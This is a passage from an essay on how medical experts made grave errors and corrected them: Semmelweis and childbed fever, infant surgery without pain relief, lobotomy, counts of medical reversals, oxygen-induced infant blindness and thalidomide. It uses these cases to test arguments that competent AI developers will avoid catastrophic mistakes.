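| November 1846 to March 1847 | 75 of 1,523 | 4.9% | A different assistant, who did few post-mortems |
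| April 1847 | 57 of 312 | 18.3% | Semmelweis back as assistant |
| May 1847 | 36 of 294 | 12.2% | Chlorine washing begins in mid-month |
| June 1847 to February 1849 | 122 of 6,189 | 2.0% | Chlorine washing |

The fall in deaths during the winter of 1846 to 1847 came before chlorine handwashing, but it is consistent with Semmelweis's theory because it coincided with his replacement by an assistant named Breit, who rarely took students to post-mortems. Deaths rose again when Semmelweis returned. He regularly dissected dead mothers, partly to find out what was killing them, so his greater diligence made the ward more dangerous.

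The hospital's records understated the danger because, when too many women fell ill, the doctors' clinic moved them to other wards, where their deaths did not count against it. Semmelweis estimated that it moved 60 to 80 of the 255 women admitted in May 1841. The transfers stopped once washing began, so the true improvement was probably greater than the table suggests. But healthier women may have found it easier to avoid the days when the doctors' clinic admitted patients. That would have left the clinic with patients more likely to die for other reasons, making the comparison slightly less clear.

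### Why many doctors rejected Semmelweis's results

Some of the doctors who rejected Semmelweis's results had reasons to doubt them, although in the popular legend he proved his case and arrogant doctors ignored him. In 1841, before the handwashing began, the clinic's monthly death rate had ranged from 0.74% to 22.55%, so a run of good months was not obviously due to washing. An 1850 editorial in the *Gazette médicale de Paris* argued that the later fall in deaths might have "a completely different circumstance" as its cause. Kadar and Croft, who translated the editorial in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* (2020), believe that Johann Klein, the head of the clinic, rejected the results for the same reason.

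The death rates in the midwives' clinic are the best evidence against this objection. In 1848, the first full year of washing, 12.7 women died per 1,000 births in the doctors' clinic and 13.3 in the midwives' clinic. The doctors' rate had fallen by 85.7 per 1,000 from its average for 1840 to 1846. The midwives' rate had also fallen, by 22.9, although the chlorine rule applied only to the doctors' clinic. If whatever helped the midwives' patients helped the doctors' patients equally, it explains about a quarter of the fall in the doctors' clinic, and washing probably prevented the remaining 63 or so deaths per 1,000. The sceptics were right that other things were changing, but those changes were too small to explain the result.

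Few people had these figures at first. Ferdinand von Hebra, a supporter, announced the discovery in December 1847 by comparing two exceptionally bad months with the months after washing began. Klein compared the first five months of 1847 with the last seven and saw a fall from 5.6% to 3.04%, according to *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025). The 5.6% was probably wrong, because Semmelweis's own table lists 912 births for February when the correct number was almost certainly 312. The corrected rate is 7.8%.

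The last months of 1847 were also worse than they needed to be. At first Semmelweis required doctors to wash their hands in chlorine solution only when they entered the ward. In October, doctors examined a woman with an infected cancer of the womb before examining the other women in her row, and 11 of the next 12 women developed childbed fever. He realised that living patients could also be a source of infection and ordered doctors to disinfect their hands before every examination.

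Semmelweis could not explain how such a small amount of matter could kill anyone. Carl Levy, a professor in Copenhagen, objected that whatever was left under a doctor's fingernails was too little to do so, which was reasonable before scientists knew that bacteria multiply. Semmelweis and a colleague put infected matter into nine rabbits and found similar damage in seven, but later experiments gave less clear results. He also insisted that decaying matter was involved in every case of childbed fever. To accept this, doctors would have had to abandon their existing theories without a good replacement. The philosopher Dana Tulodziecki argues in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis* that Semmelweis was not the excellent reasoner other philosophers have taken him for.

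He also waited 13 years to publish his own full account, although friends urged him to write. The book appeared in 1860 and filled more than 500 pages, many of them repetitive attacks on his critics. In a James Lind Library article, Loudon describes him as dogmatic and intolerant of criticism to the point of paranoia. He died in an asylum in 1865.

Semmelweis did have powerful supporters among Vienna's most distinguished doctors, including Hebra, the pathologist Carl von Rokitansky and the physician Josef Skoda. *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, a notice in an American journal in 1852, called his evidence overwhelming. But Klein controlled the clinic. In 1848 Skoda persuaded the faculty to set up a commission to examine the results, including the lower death rate among women who had given birth in the street before reaching the hospital. Klein protested at being excluded, the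 ministry intervened, and the commission never began work. Semmelweis lost access to the data on street births, and Klein refused to extend his appointment.

Historians disagree about how much influence Semmelweis had. Loudon thinks he had very little effect on obstetrics, which adopted antiseptics in the 1880s through the surgeon Joseph Lister. Lynøe and colleagues say that many doctors adopted chlorine washing while rejecting the theory behind it. In Vienna, the doctors' clinic continued the washing half-heartedly after he left, and 9.1% of its patients died in 1854. Yet from 1848 to 1859, women died in 3.57% of deliveries there, compared with 3.06% in the midwives' clinic. The large gap that had made women fear the doctors' clinic had almost closed, which suggests that even his opponents kept part of his method.

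### Operations on babies without pain relief

Surgeons and anaesthetists operated on many newborns with little or no pain relief well into the 1980s. They commonly gave a muscle relaxant, which paralyses the body but does not relieve pain, sometimes with nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic gas. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* cites one set of figures from that decade in which 77% of newborns having surgery to close a blood vessel near the heart received a relaxant alone or with nitrous oxide.

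In 1656 a surgeon wrote that pain must be worse for a newborn than for an adult, and worse still for one born early. But the belief that babies felt little pain grew stronger in the 19th century. *In 1985, A Newborn Underwent Heart Surgery Without Pain Relief* (Felton, 2025) describes how Alfred Genzmer, a German researcher, pricked nearly 60 infants with pins in the 1870s until they bled. He reported no sign of discomfort in premature babies. He noticed that their eyes sometimes became wetter, but decided that this was unrelated.

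Later doctors had a more sophisticated theory. They knew that a newborn's brain was immature and thought that its cries and movements were reflexes that did not involve the higher brain. On this theory, nothing a baby did could count as evidence of pain. Some added that babies would not remember pain and so could not interpret it as adults do. Others suggested that babies had evolved a high pain threshold to protect them during birth.

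Anaesthetists also had a better reason for caution. Opiates can stop a baby's breathing, and many doctors believed anaesthetics were toxic to the newborn heart, as *Frontiers in Pain Research* recounts. To avoid these dangers, they developed a light form of anaesthesia called the Liverpool technique. *Fetal Pain*, a 2026 review, says many doctors in the 1980s cited the risks of opiates rather than evidence that babies felt nothing. *Neonatal pain perception, management and review of practises among medical workers* reports that only 13% of children's anaesthetists in a late-1980s survey in Britain and Ireland thought newborn infants felt no pain. Opinion may already have been changing, but the figure suggests that fear of the drugs did at least as much as disbelief to keep the practice going.

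An anaesthetist who gave a baby too much of an opiate might kill it and have to explain the death. If the anaesthetist gave none, the baby might suffer terribly without anyone noticing, because the muscle relaxant kept it from moving or crying. Even a kind and careful anaesthetist would learn from experience to fear the opiate more than the pain.

Jeffrey Lawson was born at 26 weeks in February 1985, weighing 680 grams. Surgeons in Washington, D.C., opened his chest to treat his heart while he was awake, and the anaesthetist gave him only Pavulon, a muscle relaxant. He died five weeks after the operation according to Felton, or five months according to *To know where we came from* (Andersen, 2020). His mother, Jill Lawson, learned only after his death that he had had no pain relief, and she began a public campaign for proper anaesthesia. She wrote that she would never have believed a doctor,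 however senior, who told her that babies felt no pain, and asked what made her so different from the thousands of physicians who did believe it.

### How Anand tested the practice

Kanwaljeet Anand, a children's doctor then working in Oxford, studied how surgery affects a baby's body, which let him avoid the question of what the baby feels. In a randomised trial published in 1987, his team studied 16 premature babies having the same kind of heart-vessel operation as Jeffrey. All received nitrous oxide, and some also received fentanyl, a strong opiate, at 10 micrograms per kilogram. The babies without fentanyl had much higher levels of adrenaline, noradrenaline and cortisol, the body's main stress hormones, for up to 24 hours. They also needed more help with breathing after surgery and had more problems with their circulation and metabolism.

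A second trial included 36 newborns having operations other than heart surgery, 27 of them born at term and nine premature. The team compared nitrous oxide alone with nitrous oxide plus halothane, an anaesthetic gas. Babies who received halothane had lower peaks of the same hormones.

Stress hormones are only a proxy for pain, since they can rise for other reasons, and 16 babies is a very small sample. But the fentanyl trial also measured outcomes that mattered even to doctors who didn't believe in infant pain. Anaesthetists had withheld opiates to keep babies safe, and what they feared most was the effect on breathing. The babies who received fentanyl recovered better and did not need more ventilator support than the others.

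Anand and Paul Hickey also published a review in 1987 of evidence on the nerves, hormones and behaviour of newborns. Another researcher recalls in *Personal perspectives* helping to develop a coding system for babies' facial movements, the first reliable measure of their reactions to pain. In 2015 an Oxford team scanned sleeping infants while lightly poking their feet and found activity in 18 of the 20 brain regions that are active in adults in pain.

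*New techniques, new challenges* acknowledges that not all doctors responded quickly to the trials. Andersen gives Jill Lawson's campaign as much credit for the change as Anand's research. Lawson made the public angry about the practice, and Anand gave anaesthetists reason to believe they could safely stop it.

### Lobotomy and the quiet patient

Lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain, became popular on much thinner evidence. The Swiss psychiatrist Gottlieb Burckhardt had removed brain tissue from six mental patients in the late 1880s and claimed success in three. *Magnetic Resonance-Guided Focused Ultrasound Surgery for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorders* recounts that other doctors condemned his work and he stopped. In 1935 two American researchers reported that two disturbed apes had become calmer after an operation on their frontal lobes.

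Egas Moniz, a Portuguese neurologist, believed that people with some mental illnesses were trapped in fixed patterns of thought. He thought that cutting the fibres between the frontal lobes and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, might release them. *The Legacy of Egas Moniz* traces his idea partly to the ape experiments. He and the surgeon Almeida Lima first destroyed the fibres by injecting alcohol, and later cut them with a wire-like instrument. Moniz reported that seven of their first 20 patients recovered, seven improved somewhat and six stayed the same.

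Moniz had no comparison group, although severe depression often lifts without surgery. He also judged his own results. In 1937 he called the operation "always safe" and mentioned no adverse events, according to *The Evolution of Modern Ablative Surgery*. José de Matos Sobral Cid, whose hospital had supplied the first patients, saw them when they came back and thought the operation had diminished their personalities.

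Moniz was a competent scientist. Doctors still use cerebral angiography, the method he invented in 1927 to make the brain's blood vessels visible on X-rays. He was nominated for the Nobel Prize for it in several years but won in 1949 for the lobotomy, which *Egas Moniz*, a history of his work, rightly calls the far less important contribution. The prize extended his prestige to the whole field of psychosurgery. But his skill at imaging blood vessels did not make him good at judging whether a mental patient was better off. Kahneman and Klein found a similar limit in other professionals whose expertise covered only part of their work.

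The neurologist Walter Freeman and the neurosurgeon James Watts began operating in the United States in 1936. Their first patient, Alice Hammatt, had depression. Six days after surgery she was disoriented and agitated and had difficulty with language, but her doctors considered the operation a success (Porfyri and Tarantili, 2025, *A historical overview on the rise and downfall of psychosurgery*).

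Freeman and Watts at first recommended lobotomy only for severe illness that nothing else had helped. Other doctors used it much more freely, partly because they had few other treatments and partly to relieve overcrowded asylums, according to *Evolution in the Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders*. In 1946 Freeman began using a quicker method he had adapted from an Italian psychiatrist's. He pushed an instrument like an ice pick through the thin bone above the eye and moved it from side to side. The method needed no operating theatre or neurosurgeon, so he could teach it to asylum psychiatrists across the country. Watts objected, and the two men stopped working together.

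Doctors in the United States performed 40,000 to 50,000 lobotomies, by common estimates. Freeman performed about 3,500 of them and continued until 1967, long after most doctors had stopped.

Violent or distressed patients were a daily problem for nurses and relatives. After a lobotomy, many became calm, and some could go home. Staff could easily see these changes and recorded them as improvement. The operation could also take away a person's initiative, judgment and depth of feeling, but these losses were harder to see on a crowded ward, and patients who had lost initiative seldom complained. Calmness became a proxy for recovery, as the suppression of irregular heartbeats later became a proxy for survival. But lobotomy could make patients calm by damaging the abilities they needed to object.

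Critics objected to lobotomy at the time. Nolan Lewis, director of the New York State Psychiatric Institute, asked in the late 1940s whether quieting a patient was a cure or only made things easier for the nurses. In *Cybernetics* (1948), the mathematician Norbert Wiener linked the operation's popularity to easier custodial care, and observed that killing the patients would make it easier still. The Soviet Union banned lobotomy in 1950. American asylum doctors could hear these objections, but they still had wards full of people they did not know how to help.

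French psychiatrists first used the drug chlorpromazine for psychosis in 1952, and it gave doctors an alternative to lobotomy. It calmed many patients and reduced hallucinations and delusions, and doctors could stop giving it if it did harm. *Dromokaition Psychiatric Hospital of Athens* describes one hospital that introduced lobotomy in 1948 and gradually abandoned it in the 1950s as such drugs arrived and opinion abroad changed. Chlorpromazine met the asylums' need for quieter patients more cheaply but did not prove that lobotomy harmed people, so doctors could give up the operation without first admitting that the critics were right.

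### What kept the harm going

Doctors were partly responsible for their patients' silence. The muscle relaxant kept babies still, and lobotomy could make adults passive. The women in Vienna did speak up, but they were poor, many were unmarried, and they depended on the hospital for free care. Doctors had reason to be wary of rumours, but no good reason to ignore one that matched their own death registers.

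Professional status mattered most in the case of childbed fever. Chlorine was cheap and washing took minutes, so money cannot explain much of the resistance in Vienna. But to accept Semmelweis's results, doctors had to believe that they had killed women they were trying to save, and the hardest-working doctors had the most deaths to regret. A less able doctor would have found the idea just as painful but would have had fewer arguments against it. Meigs and Hodge used their learning to defend a conclusion that protected them, and their professorships gave them an audience.

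Careers and institutions had more influence on lobotomy than on withholding anaesthesia from babies. Freeman had built his reputation on lobotomy, and asylum directors needed emptier and quieter wards. Doctors gained no fame from withholding anaesthesia. They continued because their teachers had taught them to, and because they would be blamed for a death from an opiate but not for a baby's pain.

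Gordon, Semmelweis and Anand were all highly trained, and they needed that training to collect evidence that patients could not collect for themselves, so their cases do not show that competent people are usually blind to harm. But Gordon's colleagues in Aberdeen turned against him, and Semmelweis was only an assistant in Vienna, so other people decided what happened to their findings. A profession's safety therefore depends less on its average ability than on whether someone with less power can make those in charge look at the evidence.

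Dissenters are often wrong, too, and histories usually leave out the many whose complaints came to nothing. Doctors could not have adopted every new theory of childbed fever. But the effort of checking a complaint is usually small compared with the harm of ignoring a true one. Anand needed 16 babies for his first trial. Skoda's commission would mostly have had to count deaths that the hospital had already recorded.

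## How often established medical practice proves wrong

Bloodletting, the radical mastectomy and the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts are famous because they went wrong. Anyone who wants to show that experts blunder can pick such cases from centuries of medicine and leave out everything that worked. A few cases refute the claim that very skilled people never make grave mistakes, but LeCun and Pinker need only claim that a catastrophe is very unlikely. We can't judge how likely one is from a list of disasters. We need a base rate, which is the share of all comparable practices that turned out badly.

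Howick, Koletsi and colleagues (2022) note in *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective* that the heart drugs and infant sleep advice are well-known examples, and that some critics within medicine also call them exceptions in an age of penicillin and much longer lives. Several teams have therefore tried to count failures systematically.

### Counting reversals in leading journals

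Most of these teams count medical reversals, in which a better study finds that an established practice is no better than a lesser or earlier one. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) reviewed all 2,044 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 1,344 that concerned a medical practice, 363 tested one that doctors already used. The established practice did no better than a lesser treatment in 146 of the 363 (40%) and did better in 138 (38%). The other 79 were inconclusive.

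Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, extended the search to *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017, and to the *New England Journal* from 2011 to 2017, so the two counts don't overlap. Of the 3,017 randomised trials of a medical practice they found, 1,644 tested established practices, meaning those already used outside research. The practice failed in 415 of these. They then looked for systematic reviews of each practice and dropped 19 cases in which a review contradicted the trial, leaving 396 reversals.

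The 396 reversals are reported as 13% of all the randomised trials. But a trial of a new drug can't reverse an established practice, so the share should be calculated from only the 1,644 trials of established practices, which gives 24%. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the reversals. For the rest, the reviews were inconclusive or didn't exist. Counting only the confirmed reversals lowers the share to 13%.

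*The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* lists 64 reversals among 495 randomised trials of established practice published in leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018.

In *Cross-sectional evaluation of medical reversals among National Institute of Health guideline practices*, Kacew, Haslam and colleagues (2024) collected 224 new COVID-19 practices that US health authorities had recommended or authorised in a hurry. By late 2023 they could find randomised trials of only 72, and 25 of those practices had failed.

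| Count | Tests of practices already in use | Reversals | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prasad and colleagues, one general journal | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Kacew and colleagues, COVID-19 practices | 72 | 25 | 35% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues, three general journals | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, cancer journals | 495 | 64 | 13% |

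Herrera-Perez and colleagues defined a reversal leniently, counting a practice as established if a guideline recommended it or if they could show that anyone used it outside research. When a peer reviewer asked whether this was too permissive, they called it "a fair point" and acknowledged that use of these practices might range from slight to nearly universal.

A practice also counts as reversed if a trial fails to show that it works. One trial on the list offered women yearly mammograms from about the age of 40. Their death rate from breast cancer was 17% lower than that of women who had the usual care, but the confidence interval ran from 34% lower to 4% higher, so the trial neither proved a benefit nor ruled out a worthwhile one. Another reversal, of the sleeping pill zopiclone, comes from a trial with 46 patients.

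A trial that overturns a practice may itself be wrong. *Reproducibility of Published Randomized Controlled Trial Results in Cardiovascular Surgery* describes a search by Niven and colleagues for repeat trials of 158 intensive care practices. They found repeats for only 66, and the results for more than half of those were inconsistent with the original study.

### Which practices researchers test

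Prasad's team found a 40% failure rate among practices that researchers had chosen to test, in studies that one journal had chosen to publish. The figure was soon applied to medical practice more broadly. The Advisory Board (2013), a healthcare research firm, reported that about 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective. Kacew and colleagues, who include Prasad, make a similar mistake when they write that the earlier study found reversals in 40% of "widely adopted medical practices".

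Researchers tend to test practices that somebody already doubts. Trials are expensive, and few ethics committees would let half the patients go without a treatment that plainly works. Suppose medicine has 1,000 practices and 100 of them are useless. Doctors doubt 200 practices, including 80 of the useless ones, and trust the other 800, including the remaining 20. If researchers test 150 of the doubted practices and ten of the trusted ones, about 60 of the 160 will fail. The published failure rate will be about 38%, although only 10% of all practices are useless.

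But the same selection leaves errors undetected. In this example, almost all of the 20 useless practices that doctors trust would go untested. Many surgeons refused to join Fisher's mastectomy trial because they were sure they knew the answer. So the counts probably exaggerate how often ordinary practice fails, but they may miss many of the cases that matter most for the competence argument, those in which a whole profession is confidently wrong.

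Funding also affects which errors are found, because a company has little to gain from testing a product that already sells. Industry was the only funder of 9% of the studies behind the 396 reversals, but it funded 35% to 49% of the trials registered from 2006 to 2014.

Kacew and colleagues counted the untested COVID-19 practices, so their data show how much the error rate depends on them. They found no randomised trial for 152 of the 224 practices. The authorities were wrong 11% of the time if all 152 worked, and 79% of the time if none did. The 35% observed among tested practices applies to the whole set only if those practices were typical.

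Starting from guidelines gives a much lower figure. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Gholami, Khan and colleagues, 2021) compared successive versions of 129 guidelines on diseases of the gut and liver, published between 1990 and 2019, and found only 11 reversed recommendations. Since a guideline usually makes many recommendations, the rate for each one must be very low. However, the count leaves out errors that medical societies hadn't noticed, as well as cases in which a society replaced the old recommendation with a new one.

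Harris and Buchbinder, in *How doctors are betraying the Hippocratic oath*, cite an estimate that around 30% of medical care is ineffective and another 10% is harmful. This is a share of care, which can differ from the share of established practices that are wrong. For example, giving an antibiotic for a cold is ineffective care, even though antibiotics are an effective treatment for bacterial infections.

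### Treatments without good evidence

Howick and colleagues asked how many treatments have strong evidence in their favour. They drew 1,567 treatments from a random sample of 2,428 reviews by Cochrane, an international network that combines the results of medical studies. Researchers had compared each treatment with a placebo, no treatment or usual care. Cochrane's reviewers grade how far the evidence can be trusted, from very low to high. Only 87 treatments (5.6%) had both high-quality evidence of a statistically significant benefit on the main outcome and a favourable verdict from the reviewers.

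Most of the treatments (1,409) had no high-quality evidence on that outcome in either direction. Of the 158 that did, 106, or about two-thirds, showed a significant benefit. The paper therefore doesn't show that the other 94% don't work, though its title is easily read that way. Howick and colleagues acknowledge that the grading may be too strict, and that treatments with dramatic effects may be less likely to appear in such reviews. Their result shows that doctors often act without strong evidence, as the surgeons and cardiologists in earlier cases did, but not how often they are wrong.

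The figures on harm are more relevant to the question of grave error, but they are limited. The reviews measured harm for only 577 of the treatments, leaving nearly two-thirds without figures, and found statistically significant harm for 127. The recorded harm was death for just two of those. Many of the 127 may still do more good than harm, since useful drugs often have side effects.

Most reversals likewise concern treatments that fail to help, not treatments that kill. For example, doctors gave stroke patients thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10.0% of those with stockings developed clots, compared with 10.5% of those without. The stockings also caused more side effects, but did far less serious harm than the heart drugs in CAST.

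A few reversals are more serious. Surgeons began to operate on the beating heart during bypass surgery because they feared that stopping it was dangerous. In one trial, patients who had the newer operation were 28% more likely to die within five years. But another trial, with 4,752 patients, found little difference in a combined measure of deaths and serious complications. Herrera-Perez and colleagues sorted their 396 reversals by medical specialty and type of treatment, not by the number of people harmed, so their total is little help in estimating how common deadly errors are.

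### What medicine got right

Prasad's team also found that, of the 981 articles that tested a new practice, 756 (77%) reported that it was better than the existing one. Journals are more likely to publish positive results, so neither this figure nor the 40% represents medicine as a whole, but both come from the same ten years of the same journal.

Anaesthesia has one of the best safety records in medicine. Bainbridge and colleagues, in a 2012 review in *The Lancet*, combined 87 studies covering more than 21 million anaesthetics. Before the 1970s, anaesthesia alone killed about 357 patients per million. The rate fell to 52 in the 1970s and 1980s and to 34 in the 1990s and 2000s, a decline of about 90%, even though surgeons were operating on sicker patients. Differences between the hospitals and countries studied, and in how the cause of each death was judged, are unlikely to explain such a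 large fall.

Yet during those decades many anaesthetists still gave newborns little or no pain relief. The same profession, with much the same training, greatly reduced one harm while continuing another. Judging anaesthetists' competence by either record alone would be misleading.

Longer lives are weaker evidence of doctors' good judgment because better hygiene and rising prosperity explain at least part of the increase, as Howick and colleagues point out. Survival rates for individual diseases are clearer evidence. In the early 1960s, the most common childhood leukaemia killed nearly all the children who developed it, but in rich countries about nine in ten now survive.

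A reversal can count as a success, because it means somebody tested an accepted practice and published an unwelcome result. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies the reliability of research, described the 146 reversals as success stories, according to Medical Xpress' *Researchers identify 146 contemporary medical practices offering no net benefits* (2013). This supports the correction version of the competence argument, but only if errors are discovered soon enough. Ioannidis had earlier told Ipaktchian (2012) that many practices that failed in trials had been adopted long before, with little or no evidence.

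### A fair comparison for a grave error

A fair comparison for a catastrophic AI design would include every medical practice that leading experts endorsed and that could have killed or disabled large numbers of people if they were wrong. Practices would be selected by how they looked when doctors adopted them. The base rate would be the share that did grave harm on balance, compared with the alternatives available at the time, and that doctors still continued for 20 years or more. Neither a list of disasters nor a count of reversals provides this rate.

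Putting infants to sleep on their fronts and bloodletting for pneumonia would probably count as errors under this definition. Smallpox vaccination and insulin would count as successes. A later analysis linked hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 to more deaths, but it would not count as a lasting error because the FDA authorised its emergency use in March 2020 and withdrew the authorisation that June.

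Nobody has a clean count of lasting errors in medical practice. No register lists every practice that doctors have adopted, and historians could reasonably count bloodletting as one practice or as a hundred, one for each disease. Herrera-Perez and colleagues spent about 7,000 hours searching just three journals. They recorded when a trial contradicted each practice, but a count of lasting errors would also need the date when doctors adopted it. A peer reviewer asked about the time between the two, or "reversal latency", and the paper gives no figures for it. In the guidelines that Gholami and colleagues studied, the version that reversed the advice came 4 to 15 years after the old one, but doctors may have followed the practice long before it entered a guideline.

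Even a complete register would miss errors that nobody has discovered, and it could not yet record the harm that a practice adopted in 2015 might do over 20 years. The size of the harm is often uncertain too. For example, the number of deaths caused by encainide and flecainide is disputed.

Even if each practice has a low error rate, a profession can have a high chance of disaster. Suppose that 1% of high-stakes practices go gravely wrong for decades and that a profession adopts 200 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 87%. Even at a rate of 0.1%, it is 18%. The medical record gives no reason to think that most of what experts do is dangerous, but a single catastrophic error in AI could be too many, so the competence argument requires much stronger assurance than evidence that most practices are safe. Medicine could recover from its worst mistakes because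 each harmed only some patients and doctors remained able to change the treatment.

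## What ended harmful practices and how long it took

Cardiologists largely stopped using two heart drugs soon after a trial showed in 1989 that they were killing patients. Obstetricians took more than 30 years to widely adopt disinfection after Semmelweis first showed that it saved mothers. Medicine eventually corrected both errors, but the argument that competent developers will correct their mistakes requires them to do so before the harm grows too large. It therefore matters why some corrections happen quickly.

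### Oxygen that blinded premature babies

In February 1941 the Boston paediatrician Stewart Clifford visited a three-month-old girl, born prematurely, whose eyes jerked and had turned cloudy, and told her family he was afraid she could not see. Within a week he saw a second case. Doctors later named the disease retrolental fibroplasia, after the scar tissue that forms behind the lens. By 1953 it had blinded about 10,000 children, 7,000 of them born in the United States, according to *Retrolental Fibroplasia*, a history by the paediatrician William Silverman published on the website Neonatology on the Web.

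The cause was oxygen, which doctors had introduced as a treatment to protect these babies. In the early 1940s many doctors came to believe that a lack of oxygen too slight to notice was damaging premature babies' brains. Manufacturers then built incubators that could supply high concentrations of oxygen day and night, and hospitals gave it even to babies who seemed well. High oxygen levels make the retina's immature blood vessels wither. The vessels later regrow abnormally, and in some babies they bleed, scar and pull the retina away from the back of the eye.

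Well-equipped hospitals did the most damage. In Melbourne, Kate Campbell reported in 1951 that 23 of 123 premature babies (19%) at a hospital with piped oxygen and modern cots had developed the disease, compared with 4 of 58 (7%) at two hospitals that used less oxygen.

Researchers proposed more than 50 causes of retrolental fibroplasia and tested only four of them in prospective trials. In *The Lesson of Retrolental Fibroplasia* (1977), Silverman describes how he came to believe, wrongly, that the hormone ACTH worked against the disease. In 1950 he and his colleagues gave it to a baby with early signs. The baby's eyes improved, worsened when the doctors lowered the dose, and improved again when they raised it. The doctors then treated 31 babies, and 25 left hospital with normal eyes. At another hospital, six of seven untreated babies went blind.

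ACTH looked like a cure, but two untreated babies had also recovered, so Silverman's team ran a randomised trial. About a third of the babies given ACTH went blind, compared with a fifth of those not given it, and more of the ACTH babies died. Roughly three-quarters of babies with early signs of the disease turned out to recover on their own.

The evidence about oxygen was also confusing. Doctors in Paris found no more scarring in babies who had continuous high oxygen than in those who had little. In New Orleans, 96 very small babies had spent at least four weeks in about 50% oxygen, and none had the disease. Arnall Patz, a trainee eye doctor in Washington, at first thought oxygen was an unlikely cause. When he and the nursery director Leroy Hoeck applied for $4,000 to test it, reviewers feared they would "kill a lot of babies" in the low-oxygen group. Some of the older nurses shared this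 fear and secretly turned the oxygen on at night.

In the trial Patz published in 1952, the disease became severe in 7 of the 28 high-oxygen babies and in none of the 37 others, according to Neonatology on the Web. But he had assigned babies alternately rather than randomly and gave no survival figures, so the trial did not reassure doctors who worried about withholding oxygen.

### The cooperative trial of 1953–54

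Most of the specialists who met in Bethesda early in 1953 wanted a larger trial. A minority thought the case against oxygen was already strong enough to make such a trial immoral, and others feared that restricting oxygen would cause deaths and brain damage. The planners chose a design that limited both the danger of giving oxygen and the danger of restricting it.

Eighteen hospitals enrolled babies who weighed 1.5 kilograms or less and had survived their first 48 hours. The hospitals telegraphed a centre in Detroit about each baby, and the centre telegraphed back the treatment. One baby in every set of three was randomly assigned to routine care, which meant more than 50% oxygen for 28 days. The other two received oxygen only when clinically needed, and never above 50%. After three months, 68 babies had entered the routine group and the investigators saw no systematic difference in deaths.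 As planned, they then gave the restricted treatment to every baby enrolled during the remaining nine months.

Of 786 babies, 586 survived and had adequate eye examinations. Scarring developed in 12 of the 53 given routine oxygen (23%) and 35 of the 533 given restricted oxygen (7%). Overall mortality in the two groups was 22% and 21%, according to *Oxygen diffusion kinetics, buffering capacity and phenotype*. Most of the restricted group entered the trial after the routine group had closed, which weakens the comparison slightly, but the difference was large and matched Patz's result.

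The biochemist V. Everett Kinsey announced the findings in September 1954. Within a year doctors had widely changed their practice, and the epidemic ended. The correction took about three years from Campbell's report and two from the first controlled trial.

### Deaths after doctors restricted oxygen

The trial's final analysis linked scarring to the number of days in oxygen, not to the concentration. Hospitals nevertheless adopted a 40% ceiling on concentration, a rule the trial had not tested but which both a small trial at Bellevue Hospital and New York City's health department had recommended. Lawsuits over blinded children then made doctors afraid to exceed it.

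The trial also enrolled no baby younger than 48 hours, so it could not show whether restricting oxygen was safe in the first two days of life, but doctors restricted it from birth anyway. The planners had excluded younger babies because they reasoned that the many early deaths would provide no information about eyes, and the exclusion placated the nurses.

The first sign of trouble came more than five years later, from Johns Hopkins Hospital. About 12% of premature babies there had died within a week of birth in 1954–58, compared with 8% in 1944–48, when oxygen was plentiful. According to Neonatology on the Web, this finding drew little response, and the next well-known review of the question came 14 years later.

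In 1973 the London physiologist Kenneth Cross estimated that restricting oxygen for premature babies had caused more than 700 extra deaths a year in England and Wales while preventing about 50 cases of blindness. He put the toll at "some 16 deaths" for each baby who kept its sight. Cross assumed that, without the restriction, deaths on the day of birth would have kept falling along their earlier curve. Silverman points out that the break in the curve also coincided with the introduction of new drugs for infection, some of which later proved dangerous to premature babies.

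Bolton and Cross (1974), in *Further Observations on Cost of Preventing Retrolental Fibroplasia*, supported Cross's estimate with data from New York, where only low-weight babies had not benefited from the general decline in deaths. Nobody can prove the estimate, but modern trials show that the trade-off Cross described is real. Almudares, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Oxygen Saturation Targeting in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, summarise a combined analysis of 4,965 very premature babies. Among babies with a lower blood-oxygen target, 19.9% died, compared with 17.1% of those with a higher target, but fewer needed treatment for eye disease (10.9% against 14.9%).

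The cooperative trial ended one of the worst epidemics of blindness that doctors have ever caused. Its authority also helped establish a policy that probably killed babies, because the investigators had not measured the deaths most relevant to judging that policy.

### Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide

Thalidomide is a sedative that the German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling in 1957. It reached 46 countries, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Thalidomide damages growing blood vessels, so a woman who took even one tablet during a particular fortnight of early pregnancy could have a baby with shortened or missing limbs. The drug caused birth defects in more than 10,000 children.

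In 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA for permission to sell thalidomide. The application was one of the first assigned to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had just joined the agency. A company could start selling a drug 60 days after filing unless the FDA objected, and Kelsey objected repeatedly that the evidence was inadequate. According to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, the application relied on anecdotal testimony instead of clinical data, and a company executive pressed her with frequent calls, letters and visits.

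Kelsey also asked what the drug did in pregnancy. During the Second World War she had studied quinine in rabbits and learned that fetuses could not break it down, although adults could. Merrell had only poor data, all from late pregnancy, after the limbs have formed. A Cincinnati obstetrician, Ray Nulsen, had put his name to a favourable paper that Merrell's director of clinical research had written. Nulsen later testified that he had reported his results by telephone, or perhaps over lunch or golf, according to Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide*.

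Kelsey did not know that thalidomide was already deforming babies in Europe. The German paediatrician Widukind Lenz worked that out in November 1961 by visiting affected families. About 20% of the mothers mentioned the drug in his first questionnaires, and half did when he asked about it by name. Sales in Germany stopped that month.

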